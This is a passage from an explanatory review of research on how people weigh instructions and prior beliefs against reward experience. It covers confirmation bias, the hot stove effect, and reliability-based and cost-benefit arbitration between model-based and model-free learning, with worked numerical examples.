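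People learned slowly over 80 choices between C and D. Their fitted odds correspond to about 43% correct choices, compared with 66% for the equally difficult pair EF. They improved from block to block, but when the researchers later offered D against F without feedback, people were almost five times as likely to pick D. General inattention is unlikely to be the reason, because the analysis included only people who had learned the other pairs.

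### Override or distortion

Doll and colleagues considered two explanations. In the first, people learn the true values, but the instruction overrides them when they choose. In the second, the instruction distorts the learning itself, by adding weight to outcomes that agree with it and reducing the weight of the rest.

Tardiff and colleagues expressed the override as a fixed bonus, ρ, which is added to the value of D whenever D is on offer. With the softmax rule from the farm example, this gives

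P(D) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_D + ρ − Q_C)))

For the distortion, they used a model from the earlier work in which people who choose D learn more from a reward and less from its absence. Simplified to a single learning rate α, the rule is

after a reward: Q_D ← Q_D + αb(1 − Q_D)

after no reward: Q_D ← Q_D + (α/c)(0 − Q_D)

where b and c are at least 1. Suppose D pays off 30% of the time and C 70%. D's value stops drifting once the upward and downward steps balance on average, which happens at

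Q_D = 0.3b / (0.3b + 0.7/c)

If b and c are both 2, Q_D settles around 0.63, more than twice the true rate. More experience will not correct this overestimate, because the same bias distorts each new outcome.

An override with ρ = 0.33 leads to the same preference, since 0.30 + 0.33 is also 0.63. The explanations are therefore hard to tell apart using choices alone, but they differ in what happens once someone learns that the instruction was false. After an override, the person can drop the bonus and use the correct value of 0.30, but after distortion the value itself is wrong and the person has to relearn it. The difference also matters for arbitration, because an arbiter that weighs an instruction against experience needs a record of experience that the instruction has not already altered.

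Doll and colleagues simulated both possibilities as brain circuits. In each, the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus represent the instruction, while the striatum learns values from reward. When they fitted simpler learning models to people's choices, the best-fitting model supported the distortion circuit. They called the effect a confirmation bias.

Tardiff and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared models by AIC, which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. On the final choices, which people made without feedback, the fixed bonus scored 9,433 and the distortion model scored 9,756. The fixed bonus also had the lowest score during training, but there was only weak evidence that it described more people than a rival choice-based model, in which people keep choosing D until they are confident that it pays less than half the time.

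The teams may disagree partly because they tried different models. The fixed bonus was new in 2018, so the earlier comparison did not include it. The earlier work also treated choices without feedback as a fairly pure measure of learned value, which other researchers have since questioned. Tardiff and colleagues point out that people could have both kinds of bias, but a model that includes both would probably be hard to fit.

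### Genes, brain imaging and bad advice

Other studies have looked for the mechanism in the brain. *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011) compared people with different variants of genes that affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning from reward. More than 70 people gave saliva samples and learned about symbols by trial and error, according to Brown University (2011). People with the Met variant of one gene, COMT, followed the false instruction more. This variant slows the breakdown of dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and is linked to better working memory.

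Tardiff and colleagues only partly replicated this. Carriers of at least one Met copy did not differ from other people during training (p = 0.69), although the same comparison had shown an effect before. The 15 people with two copies did worse on the pair with the false instruction. Seven participants had both two Met copies and a particular variant of another dopamine gene, and all seven chose D over F every time. These groups are small, so the result needs replication.

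They also applied a weak electric current over the prefrontal cortex of some participants, which they expected to strengthen the influence of the instruction. The current slowed the move away from D between the first and second blocks of training. They found no effect later in training or in the choices without feedback, and reversing the current had no reliable effect.

In *Reduced susceptibility to confirmation bias in schizophrenia*, Doll, Waltz and colleagues found that patients with schizophrenia were less swayed by false instructions. The patients also learned less well about symbols that came without instructions, so the results don't show that being less influenced by prior beliefs makes someone a better learner.

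Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Several studies that Tardiff and colleagues review found weaker responses in reward-learning regions when people had instructions or other prior information, which suggests a third possibility, that instructions weaken learning generally. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* found that instructions changed learning about unpleasant outcomes in those two regions but not in the amygdala, so instructions may affect some parts of the brain more than others. Prentis, Tardiff and Thompson-Schill, in *Characterizing the mechanisms of instructed reinforcement learning with fMRI pattern-similarity analysis*, still treated the choice between biasing, weakening and overriding as open.

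Bad advice from other people has similar effects. In studies that Tardiff and colleagues describe, participants did worse on a gambling task after bad advice from a fellow participant and better after good advice. One of these studies found brain activity consistent with an "outcome bonus", meaning that any result counts for a little more when it follows the recommended choice. In a different experiment, people shared money more readily with partners whom the experimenters had described as morally good, even though a computer played every partner the same way.

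*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* found that people learn more from outcomes that support a choice they have just made than from outcomes that count against it. This suggests that the bias can arise without instructions or advice. Such results need careful modelling, because someone who likes to repeat choices can look like someone who discounts bad news.

### Avoiding the evidence

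A wrong belief can also last even when people interpret every outcome correctly. If they think an option is bad, they stop choosing it and no longer see its results. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones as well.

A false belief that one option is better lasts longer when both options usually turn out well. Suppose a farmer believes that the first of two fields has a good harvest in 60% of years and the second in 40%, and always plants the one that looks better. In fact, the fields are identical. If both have good harvests in 75% of years, the first field does better than expected and the farmer never tries the second. If both have good harvests in only 25% of years, the farmer's estimate for the first field soon drops below 40%. The farmer then switches and finds that the second field is just as poor.

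In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, summarized in *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), participants chose repeatedly between two equally good options that won or lost points. The researchers had first shown them one option more often than the other. People tend to associate the more common option with the more common outcome, so this led participants to believe wrongly that one option was better. When 75% of outcomes were wins, they settled on their favourite early and kept the mistaken belief to the end. When 25% were wins, they sampled the options fairly evenly and corrected it.

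Vanlooy and colleagues then tested wins and losses separately, with about 300 people in each experiment. Participants first watched 16 draws from two bags of coloured balls, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, and then made 84 draws of their own. Both bags contained the same mixture. Before and after their own draws, participants estimated the chance of drawing each colour from each bag. The table shows the average difference between their estimates for the two bags, in percentage points.

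| Possible outcomes | Share of draws with the better outcome | Believed difference before | Believed difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or nothing | 75% | 10 | 4 |
| Win or nothing | 25% | 13 | 2 |
| Loss or nothing | 75% | 9 | 7 |
| Loss or nothing | 25% | 14 | 1 |

At the end, only the belief in the third row was still reliably different from zero. The people in that row could lose money but usually didn't. They chose the bag they thought was better 60% of the time, compared with 54% for people who lost on most draws. By the last few draws, the two groups' choices no longer differed reliably.

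The experiment with wins alone did not reproduce the lasting bias that Harris and colleagues had found with wins and losses together. A small win may not have been different enough from nothing to make people stay with their favourite. Or people who avoid an expected loss may credit their own choice for it, and so see no reason to revise their view of the other bag. Vanlooy and colleagues ran the experiments separately, so any comparison is indirect.

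People formed these beliefs during the experiment, but a false belief from any source can create the same trap. A player who avoids a key because it looks like a spike is in the same position as someone who avoids the wrong bag. False instructions and selective sampling can therefore reinforce each other, because a person who keeps choosing a recommended option learns little about the alternatives.

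### Expecting what has never happened

People sometimes keep a false belief despite plenty of evidence against it, because they have an explanation for what they see. In Yu and Lagnado (2012), *The Influence of Initial Beliefs on Judgments of Probability*, 53 people played two simulated slot machines 80 times in total. Each play cost 5 pence and paid 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 pence. A table on display listed the payouts but not their probabilities. The table was accurate for 27 people, but for the other 26 it also listed prizes of 15, 20, 25 and 100 pence, which the machines never paid.

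The researchers asked people to draw pie charts of what the machines paid and how often. After 30 plays, 16 of the 26 people with the false table still included at least one prize they had never seen. After 80 plays, 8 did. Among people with the accurate table, one did so after 30 plays and nobody did after 80.

It can be reasonable to go on expecting a rare jackpot after 80 plays without one, because a prize with a 1% chance on each play would fail to appear in that many plays about 45% of the time. People with the false table also showed some learning, gradually lowering their estimates of the average payout.

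But the false table seems to have affected more than people's estimates. At the end, Yu and Lagnado asked whether playing took skill or it made no difference how people played. Eight people with the false table chose skill, compared with one in the other group. Among those with the false table, people who still expected the missing prizes were more likely to think that playing took skill.

Someone who thinks the machine rewards skill can blame a missing jackpot on their own bad play, so they could keep believing in the prize after many plays without one. The researchers asked about skill only once, after the last play, so they could not tell whether believing in skill helped people keep expecting the prizes or came afterwards.

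### When people know better

In all these cases, a wrong belief limits what people learn from experience. The opposite also happens, when people know that something is irrelevant but still learn from the rewards that follow it by chance.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a bandit task. On each turn, participants chose between two of four colours, one on the left of the screen and one on the right. Each colour had its own chance of paying a gold coin, which drifted slowly over time. The computer chose the sides at random, so the side had no effect on reward.

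The researchers made sure people knew this. About half of the 504 participants in the first experiment heard a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves. The wind blows the leaves to one side or the other, and the wizard cares only about their colour. The rest received the same information without the story. Before starting, everyone had to answer all ten quiz questions correctly, including one about the random positions.

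The simplest test uses turns on which neither of the previous two colours is available. The outcome of the last turn is then no help in making the present choice, but people were still more likely to choose the same side again after a reward. Those who had heard the story did so 47% of the time after a reward and 44% after no reward. Without the story, the figures were 48% and 43%. All four figures are below 50% because people tended to alternate sides. The influence of a reward faded over the next few turns, as it would if people were updating a value for each side.

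Ben-Artzi and colleagues also fitted a model that learns separate values for colours and sides and combines them:

V = λQ_relevant + (1 − λ)Q_irrelevant

If people ignored the side completely, λ would be 1. Separate terms in the model account for any tendency to repeat or switch regardless of reward. The researchers then reversed the task in some experiments, so that position determined the reward and colour was irrelevant.

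| Experiment | Irrelevant feature | λ (95% interval) | Chose it again after reward / no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with story (254 people) | Side | 0.94 (0.90–0.97) | 47% / 44% |
| 1, without story (250) | Side | 0.87 (0.84–0.94) | 48% / 43% |
| 3 (195) | Colour | 0.59 (0.38–0.78) | 61% / 47% |
| 4A (129) | Side | 0.88 (0.82–0.94) | 50% / 44% |
| 4B (190) | Colour | 0.78 (0.62–0.92) | 60% / 48% |

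In the fourth pair of experiments, the screen no longer showed the chosen side or colour when the outcome appeared, so people couldn't have learned simply by seeing the irrelevant feature next to a coin.

Irrelevant sides had a small effect on choices. In experiment 4A, a reward raised the chance of repeating a side by 6 percentage points, compared with 33 for a colour, which did matter. In the model, with λ = 0.94, a side that seems better by 0.5 can reverse the order of two colours only if their values differ by less than about 0.03. When colours are irrelevant and positions matter, λ = 0.59 and the limit rises to about 0.35, so colours could affect many more choices. Colours may have been harder to ignore because participants had to look at them to see which positions were available.

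People with lower λ chose the better option less often (r = 0.41 between λ and accuracy in the first experiment) and earned less. Inattention does not explain the pattern, because when the researchers simulated learners who ignored the irrelevant feature but chose at random on a third of turns, rewards did not affect which side these learners repeated.

Practice didn't help either. In the second experiment, 158 people did the version with the story for three days, with 200 turns and the same instructions and quiz each day. The daily estimates of λ were 0.89, 0.88 and 0.83, with no reliable change. By the simpler measure, the effect of reward on repeating a side was larger on the third day than on the first.

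The story may have helped a little, as λ was closer to 1 with it, but the interval for the difference includes zero. The correct knowledge in these experiments came mostly from instructions rather than lifelong experience. Participants might also have distrusted what they were told, although three days of practice gave them plenty of opportunity to check it. Ben-Artzi and colleagues do not claim that the learning is purely model-free, because they can't rule out that some people misunderstood the task despite passing the quiz.

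People who did better on a separate working memory test, which involved remembering the colours of several squares, were less affected by irrelevant features. In the studies of false instructions, by contrast, a gene variant linked to better working memory went with a stronger bias. Keeping an instruction firmly in mind may stop people from learning from coincidences when the instruction is true, but it may also stop them from discovering that an instruction is false. The genetic evidence is too weak to establish this with confidence, and none of these experiments manipulated working memory.

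Learning about irrelevant features could be useful if the world changes. Ben-Artzi and colleagues give the example of someone picking apples who rightly ignores the shape of the leaves, until a disease makes leaf shape a sign of bad fruit. A person who had kept track of leaf shape would notice the change sooner. Tracking it would do no harm as long as it didn't affect the person's choices. The experiments can't show whether people with better working memory learn less about irrelevant features, or learn just as much and suppress what they learned when they choose.

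## Arbitration by reliability

People who played the game with swapped pictures finished it once they stopped acting on what they knew about spikes and ice cream. According to one influential account, control of behavior goes to whichever source of guidance has recently predicted better. Researchers developed this idea for systems that all learn during a laboratory task, usually one model-free and one model-based, so nearly all the evidence for it concerns knowledge gained in the task.

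### Why practice makes rats insensitive to their goal

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) starts from rat experiments that resemble the human studies of unwanted food. A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers a food pellet, and then to enter the food tray to get it. Once the pellets lose their appeal, moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, as people do.

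Factors other than training also matter. Rats that can choose between two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change in value even after extensive training. Entering the tray, the last step before the food, also seems to stay sensitive, but the evidence is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the effect was reliable only across three pooled groups of rats, two of which had brain lesions.

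To explain the pattern, they proposed that a model-free and a model-based system both estimate how likely each action is to lead to food. Each estimate has an uncertainty, calculated as the variance of the values that are still possible given the rat's experience. The estimate with the lower uncertainty becomes the value of that action, and the rat chooses actions in proportion to their values. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true value, not risk. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has no uncertainty about the odds, even though the result of a toss is risky.

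The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. A model-based system links lever, pellet and tray, so one experience at the tray immediately changes the lever's value too. This makes good use of limited experience, but the system has to search through the steps to work out a value, and Daw and colleagues assumed that each step adds some noise. A model-free system avoids this noise by looking up a stored value. But it learns the lever's value from the stored value of the next step, so experience at the tray changes the lever's value slowly. Both systems also assume that the world may change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and their uncertainty never falls to zero.

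In simulations, the model-based and model-free systems started out equally uncertain, but the model-based system was less uncertain early in training. With practice, the model-free system became the less uncertain of the two about the lever, which takes an extra step of search to evaluate, but not about the tray. When there were two actions and two foods, the simulated rat had less recent experience of each, which impaired the model-free system more.

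The explanation depends heavily on the assumed noise. Without it, the model-based system would have made better use of the same data throughout, and the simulated rats would not have formed a habit of pressing the lever. Lesion studies independently support the idea of two systems, each able to take over when the other is damaged. Damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to the value of the food, while damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

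### The two-step task and the weighted mixture

A test of this kind measures an animal's behavior at a single point, after training has ended. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the two-step task to separate the two influences on every turn (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). In the spaceship version, ship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and to the blue planet 30% of the time, and ship B does the reverse.

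Suppose every ship and alien has a value of 0.4. A participant picks ship A, which makes its rarer trip to the blue planet, and the alien there hands over treasure worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, that alien's value rises to 0.7. A model-free learner also credits the ship it chose, so ship A rises to 0.7 as well. A model-based learner values each ship by the best alien on each planet, weighted by the chance of landing there:

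Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

The usual way to describe someone who does some of both is a weighted mixture:

Q = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

where the arbitration weight w is the model-based system's share.

| | Ship A | Ship B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free value | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Model-based value | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Mixture with w = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
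| Mixture with w = 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

In this example, the participant prefers to switch ships only if w is above about 0.71. Researchers can estimate each person's w from such choices over many turns.

The original experiment had 17 participants, who each made 201 sets of choices, according to lecture slides by Daw (2016). A reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice (p < 10⁻⁸), which purely model-based control would not predict. The effect of the reward also depended on whether the trip had been rare (p < 0.00005), which purely model-free control would not predict. A mixture can produce both results. But a single w per person is only an average, and it doesn't explain why the weight varies between people or from moment to moment.

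### A weight that follows recent errors

Calculating the variance of every value, as in the account of the rats, takes a lot of work. An arbiter that needed so much computation would cancel the savings from using habits. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, replaced the variances with something cheaper, a record of each system's recent prediction errors. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies the model to obsessive-compulsive disorder, sets out its steps. On each turn:

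1. Both systems learn from what happened, the model-based one from its state prediction error and the model-free one from its reward prediction error.
2. The arbiter estimates how far it can trust each system from the history of that system's errors.
3. The weight moves towards the more reliable system.
4. The weight mixes the two sets of values, and the person chooses from the result.

The state prediction error in step 1 has a simple form, which Ding (2025), in *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies*, gives as

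SPE = 1 − T(s, a, s′)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability the agent had assigned to reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. If a farmer gave wheat a 90% chance and barley 10%, and barley comes up, the error is 0.9. The farmer then raises the probability of barley by a fraction η of the error and multiplies the other probabilities by 1 − η. With η = 0.2, barley rises to 28% and wheat falls to 72%.

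For step 2, the model treats the two systems differently. It uses Bayesian inference on the history of state prediction errors to judge the model-based system. For the model-free system, it keeps a running average of the size of the reward prediction errors, ignoring their sign:

Ω ← Ω + η(|RPE| − Ω)

This η is a separate learning rate. A high Ω means rewards have often been surprising lately, so the model-free system's reliability is low.

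Step 3 makes the weight move gradually. Let a be the rate at which control passes to the model-based system and b the rate at which it passes back. In a simplified form, the weight then changes by

w ← w + a(1 − w) − bw

and settles at a/(a + b) if the rates stay the same. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it settles at 0.67. If the model-based system starts making large errors and b rises to 0.4, the weight drops to 0.47 on the next turn, then to 0.39 and 0.35, and approaches 0.33. One bad prediction therefore weakens a system's control without ending it.

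This shortcut has a drawback, because prediction errors reflect both ignorance and risk. Suppose an action leads to one place 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the agent knows these odds exactly. Its average state prediction error is still 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the odds are even, the error is 0.5 every time, and learning cannot reduce it. An arbiter that uses these errors will therefore rate a perfect model as less reliable simply because the world is less predictable. Similarly, a farmer who knows a field's average yield exactly will still make prediction errors if harvests vary from year to year.

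In more recent work, Ding reports that three types of prediction error from the two systems guide arbitration. A model-based system can also make errors about reward, as when a farmer correctly predicts a wheat crop but is wrong about its price.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found participants in the two-step task whose choices a language model reproduced better than the standard mixture model did. They used activity inside the language model to suggest what the standard model lacked, and had AI agents turn the suggestions into new models. The resulting model has a weight that changes with uncertainty, and it also includes effects of past choices and switches between simple rules.

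On data from 206 people whose data were not used to build the model, its AIC was 262.5, against 268.8 for the standard model (lower is better). On data from another 100 people, the figures were 466.0 and 478.3. The model also did better than one that the same AI agents had built from people's choices alone. But Sun and colleagues made several additions at once, so these comparisons do not show how much of the improvement came from the changing weight.

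### Looking for the arbiter in the brain

Lee and colleagues scanned people's brains during a task of this type and looked for activity that rose and fell with the quantities in their model. Activity in two regions at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex towards the side and the frontopolar cortex at the very front, tracked the reliability of both systems and the result of comparing them. When the model assigned more control to the model-based system, these regions were less strongly coupled with areas that carry model-free values. Lee and colleagues suggest that arbitration may work by holding back the model-free system.

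*Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* reviews where other parts of the calculation appear:

| Quantity | Region where activity follows it |
|---|---|
| State prediction error | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, intraparietal sulcus |
| Reward prediction error | Ventral striatum |
| Reliability of each system | Inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, frontopolar cortex |
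| Weighted mixture of values | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex |

Later studies have replicated some of these findings. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, which scanned 28 people, again found reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum and state prediction errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, as well as the insula. But the separation is sometimes less clear. In the 2011 two-step experiment, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices.

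These scans show only that brain activity correlates with a quantity in a model, so they cannot establish that a region carries out the arbitration. Any other quantity that rises and falls at the same times would produce the same result.

### When the task gets harder

A model-based system also has to do more work when there are more options to consider. To see how this affects arbitration, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) varied the number of options separately from the predictability of the transitions in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*.

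In their task, 24 adults made two choices in a row to win a silver, red or blue token. The tokens' values in cents changed on every turn, so a colour that had been valuable could become almost worthless. The first choice always had two options, and the second had two or four. An action led to its usual destination 90% of the time in predictable blocks, while in unpredictable blocks its two possible destinations were equally likely.

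The researchers measured how often people chose what an ideal planner with full knowledge of the task would have chosen. In simulations, model-based learners scored higher than model-free learners in all four conditions. But the measure is indirect, because a person who plans badly can score as low as someone who does not plan.

People tended to become more model-based as the task grew more complex, although Kim and colleagues had expected the additional options to overwhelm people's planning and push them towards model-free control. People fell back on model-free control when the task was both complex and unpredictable. The effect of complexity on the optimality of their choices therefore depended on the uncertainty (p < 0.0001 for the interaction).

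Kim and colleagues compared 117 versions of the model to find out how complexity affects the arbitration. In the version that best explained people's choices, complexity sped up the shift from model-free to model-based control, and this effect depended on uncertainty. Complexity also affected how much people explored. The original model of Lee and colleagues, which ignores complexity, explained the choices less well. The brain scans again showed that activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex followed the reliability of both systems, most strongly the higher of the two.

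Reliability alone cannot explain these results, because adding two options without changing the transition probabilities gives people no direct reason to trust their model more. People may have seen more to gain from planning when there were more ways to reach a token, but not enough to justify the effort when half of all moves had an unintended result.

### What damage to the amygdala does

Lesions, unlike scans, can test whether a brain region is necessary for arbitration. In *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025) studied monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, or to the ventral striatum. One of the competing systems learned which picture was rewarded and the other learned which side of the screen was rewarded, much like the colours and sides in the experiments on irrelevant features. Neither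 system was model-based in the sense used so far.

In each block of 80 turns, a monkey saw two new pictures, one on the left and one on the right, and chose by looking at one of them. The better option gave a reward 60%, 70% or 80% of the time, and the better and worse options swapped somewhere between turns 30 and 50. In one task, the chance of reward always depended on the picture. In the other, it depended on the picture in some blocks and on the side in others, and the monkeys had no signal of which kind of block they were in.

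The table shows how much less often the monkeys with lesions chose the better option than healthy monkeys did, in percentage points.

| What determined the reward | Amygdala damage | Ventral striatum damage |
|---|---|---|
| Always the picture | 17 | 10 |
| The picture, but it could have been the side | 11 | 21 |
| The side, but it could have been the picture | 7 | 4 (not reliable) |

The right-hand column is roughly what we would expect if damage to the ventral striatum weakens learning about pictures. The amygdala column is harder to explain this way, because monkeys with amygdala damage also did worse when only the side mattered, and did better than the other group in picture blocks when the relevant feature was uncertain.

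Woo and colleagues fitted several models to the monkeys' choices. The model that best fitted healthy monkeys adjusted the weight given to each system as their reliability changed, and had a separate, fixed setting for the baseline balance between them. According to this analysis, the amygdala affects the balance at the start of a block and is needed to shift control towards the correct system as evidence comes in. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than a brain scan can give, but it comes from only four monkeys with amygdala damage and three with damage to the ventral striatum.

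It is also not entirely clear what "reliability" should mean. Woo and colleagues tried four measures: the size of recent reward prediction errors, the value of the chosen option, the difference in value between the options, and the sum of their values. Only the first measures how well a system has predicted reward, while the others measure how strongly it favours an option or how much reward it predicts.

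### Names against harvests

A simpler version of the rule leaves out the gradual shift and divides control in proportion to reliability, written χ. For the farmer, it becomes

w = χ_sem / (χ_sem + χ_MF)

where χ_sem is the reliability of expectations based on the fields' names and χ_MF is the reliability of values learned from harvests. Suppose the names of fields have been a good guide elsewhere, which gives χ_sem = 0.8, while the farmer has had only a few harvests here and χ_MF = 0.4. The weight on the names is then 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. After the names have led to several wrong predictions, χ_sem falls to 0.2 and the weight to 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

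If the names are misleading and the farmer has tried both fields, this is enough to change the decision:

| | Grassland | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from the names | 70 | 30 |
| Learned from harvests | 25 | 75 |
| Mixture with w = 0.67 | 55 | 45 |
| Mixture with w = 0.33 | 40 | 60 |

The farmer switches to the desert when w drops below 0.56, which happens once χ_sem is below 0.5. The estimates based on the names are still 70 and 30 after the switch, because the rule reduces the influence of a false belief without correcting it. Only the ratio of the reliabilities matters, so values of 0.08 and 0.04 give the same weight as 0.8 and 0.4. A farmer with two unreliable sources therefore chooses the same way as a farmer with two reliable ones, despite having more reason to explore.

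Applying the rule to stored semantic knowledge is an inference. In the experiments above, researchers fitted it to systems that learned during the task, and lifelong knowledge may not gain and lose influence in the same way. There is some evidence of similar arbitration between other sources. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* describes evidence that the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex arbitrates between gradual learning and learning from a single event, as well as between model-based and model-free control.

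Advice is a closer comparison, because it comes from outside a person's own experience of reward. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* examined how people weigh an adviser's information against their own estimates of reward. Activity in several prefrontal regions tracked the balance between these two sources, including lateral regions that earlier studies had linked to arbitration. The pattern of activity also depended on which source people relied on, so the brain may not treat all sources alike. The comparison is still imperfect, because people could learn how good the adviser was during the experiment, whereas the farmer's ideas about deserts have a much longer history.

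### A navigation agent that uses the rule

Engineers have applied the same formula to simulated robots. In Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, four agents search a grid of 24 by 36 cells for a hidden radio transmitter. Each agent has a model-free table of values and a model-based one. The model-based table comes from a record of where each move led, which the agent replays between moves to update its values. The arbiter mixes the tables with

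P_MB = χ_MB / (χ_MB + χ_MF + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

To calculate reliability, the arbiter sorts each system's prediction errors into close to zero, clearly negative and clearly positive, and counts them. If n₀ is the count of near-zero errors and N is the total, then

χ = n₀(N + 1) / (N − n₀)

A system's reliability is the squared mean of the estimated chance that its error is near zero, divided by the variance of that estimate. Reliability is high when the system is usually right and has a long enough record to make this clear.

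Shan and colleagues also assume that the agents have already learned that doorways are good, because they tend to lead to places with a clear signal, and that areas without GPS are bad. The researchers give doorways a fixed reward of +8 and areas without GPS a fixed reward of −8, and add a bonus or penalty to the score of any move that leads to one of these places.

On average across 40 simulations, the full system was the fastest to settle on an efficient way of finding the transmitter, taking about 200 attempts. The weight on the model-based system rose during training but levelled off at a lower value in agents with the cues than in those without. Shan and colleagues explain that the cues kept agents out of areas where rewards were hard to predict, which made the model-free system more reliable.

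The result shows that the rule can work as part of a larger system, but not how much it contributes, because Shan and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed weight. It also shows little about arbitration between stored knowledge and experience, because the cues, which are the closest thing these agents have to stored knowledge, influence each move without going through the arbiter. If doorways were misleading, the arbiter could change the balance between the two tables but could not reduce the bonus for going through a doorway. The study did not test misleading cues.

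### A reliability for untested knowledge

Before the first harvest, the farmer has no record of either source's errors on this farm, so there is no way to calculate how reliable each one is. The navigation agents start with a weight of 0.5, and their arbiter counts any move missing from the model as a complete error. This makes sense when the map is empty, but it would be strange to treat the farmer's knowledge the same way, because the farmer already knows something about deserts, even if that knowledge hasn't been tested on this farm.

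One solution is to include past successes. Suppose the farmer uses the navigation agents' formula, with each of the three counts starting at 1, and the model-free source has a reliability of 77 after ten accurate predictions from harvests. If the farmer also includes ten accurate past predictions from the names, five wrong ones on this farm leave the names with a reliability of about 30 and a weight of 0.28. If the farmer includes 100 accurate past predictions, the same five errors leave the names with a reliability of about 1,573 and a weight of 0.95.

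The decision therefore depends on how many earlier observations the farmer counts as tests of the names on this farm, which the rule does not specify. A dry field in another country may be good evidence about deserts but poor evidence about whether the previous owner named the fields honestly. Because old observations keep their full weight in these counts, a source with a long record also loses control slowly when the world changes. A running average such as Ω avoids this by giving older observations less weight, but a few bad seasons would then outweigh a lifetime of correct predictions.

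### Fields the farmer has not tried

The worked example assumed that the farmer had harvested both fields. Suppose instead that the farmer has planted only the grassland and learned that it yields 25. The names have proved unreliable, and their weight has dropped to 0.33. The desert's value in the mixture is now one third of the 30 suggested by its name plus two thirds of a model-free value that is not based on any harvest. The farmer's choice therefore depends on the arbitrary number at which that model-free value started. If it started at 0, the desert comes to 10 and the farmer stays with the grassland, valued at 40. If it started at 50, the desert comes to 43 and the farmer switches.

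Meanwhile, the model-free source looks more and more reliable, because it predicts 25 and the grassland yields 25. Its record comes only from the field the farmer keeps planting, but the rule applies the resulting weight to both fields.

The older proposal of Daw and colleagues handles this better because it compares uncertainties separately for each action. For the grassland, the harvests give the more certain estimate, 25. The desert has no harvests, so the name, despite its poor record, is the better guide, and it suggests 30. A farmer who takes the higher value would plant the desert and discover that it yields 75.

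This also depends on luck. If the name had suggested 20, the same farmer would have stayed with the grassland. Daw and colleagues mention that uncertainty could also influence choice directly, by encouraging an agent to explore. With a large enough bonus for uncertainty, the farmer would try the desert whatever its name suggested.

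## Arbitration by cost and benefit, and doubts about two separate systems

Rules based on reliability ignore how much effort each source takes to use. A rival proposal is that people use the more laborious method when its extra accuracy repays the effort. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, applied this idea to model-free control, which is cheap but inaccurate, and model-based control, which is accurate but takes work. A simple way to write it is that a person plans when

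k × G > C

where G is the number of extra points per turn that planning earns on average, k is a multiplier for the stakes, and C is the extra effort of planning, expressed in points. The experiments behind this proposal again concern a task model.

### When planning pays

Planning adds very little to a player's score in the original two-step task. Suppose the best alien on the red planet gives one point 60% of the time and the best alien on the blue planet 40%. Ship A, which flies to the red planet 70% of the time, then yields an average of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 points per turn, and ship B yields 0.46. Because each ship sometimes flies to the other planet, a difference of 0.20 points between the planets becomes 0.08 between the ships. Over 200 turns, always choosing the better ship would yield about 108 points and choosing at random would yield 100, but chance alone typically shifts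 the total by about 7 points.

Kool and colleagues therefore also used a revised task. Each turn starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. Each planet has a single alien, which gives out a number of points that drifts over time.

Suppose the red planet has been giving 2 points and the purple planet 4. A participant then takes the first pair's ship to the red planet and finds that the planet now gives 8. If the second pair comes up next, a planner knows that one of its ships also goes to the red planet, so the planner takes that ship and earns 8. A model-free learner has a separate value for each ship and has learned nothing new about the second pair, so it flies to the purple planet and earns 4. If the first pair comes up again, both take the same ship.

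If such news arrives on one turn in four and the pair changes on half of all turns, planning earns an extra 4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.5 points per turn. Suppose the effort of planning feels like losing 1 point. Planning is then not worth the effort at normal stakes, but it is when every reward is multiplied by five (2.5 > 1). In the original task, even a perfect planner gains only 0.04 points per turn over random choice, or 0.2 with rewards multiplied by five, which is still less than 1.

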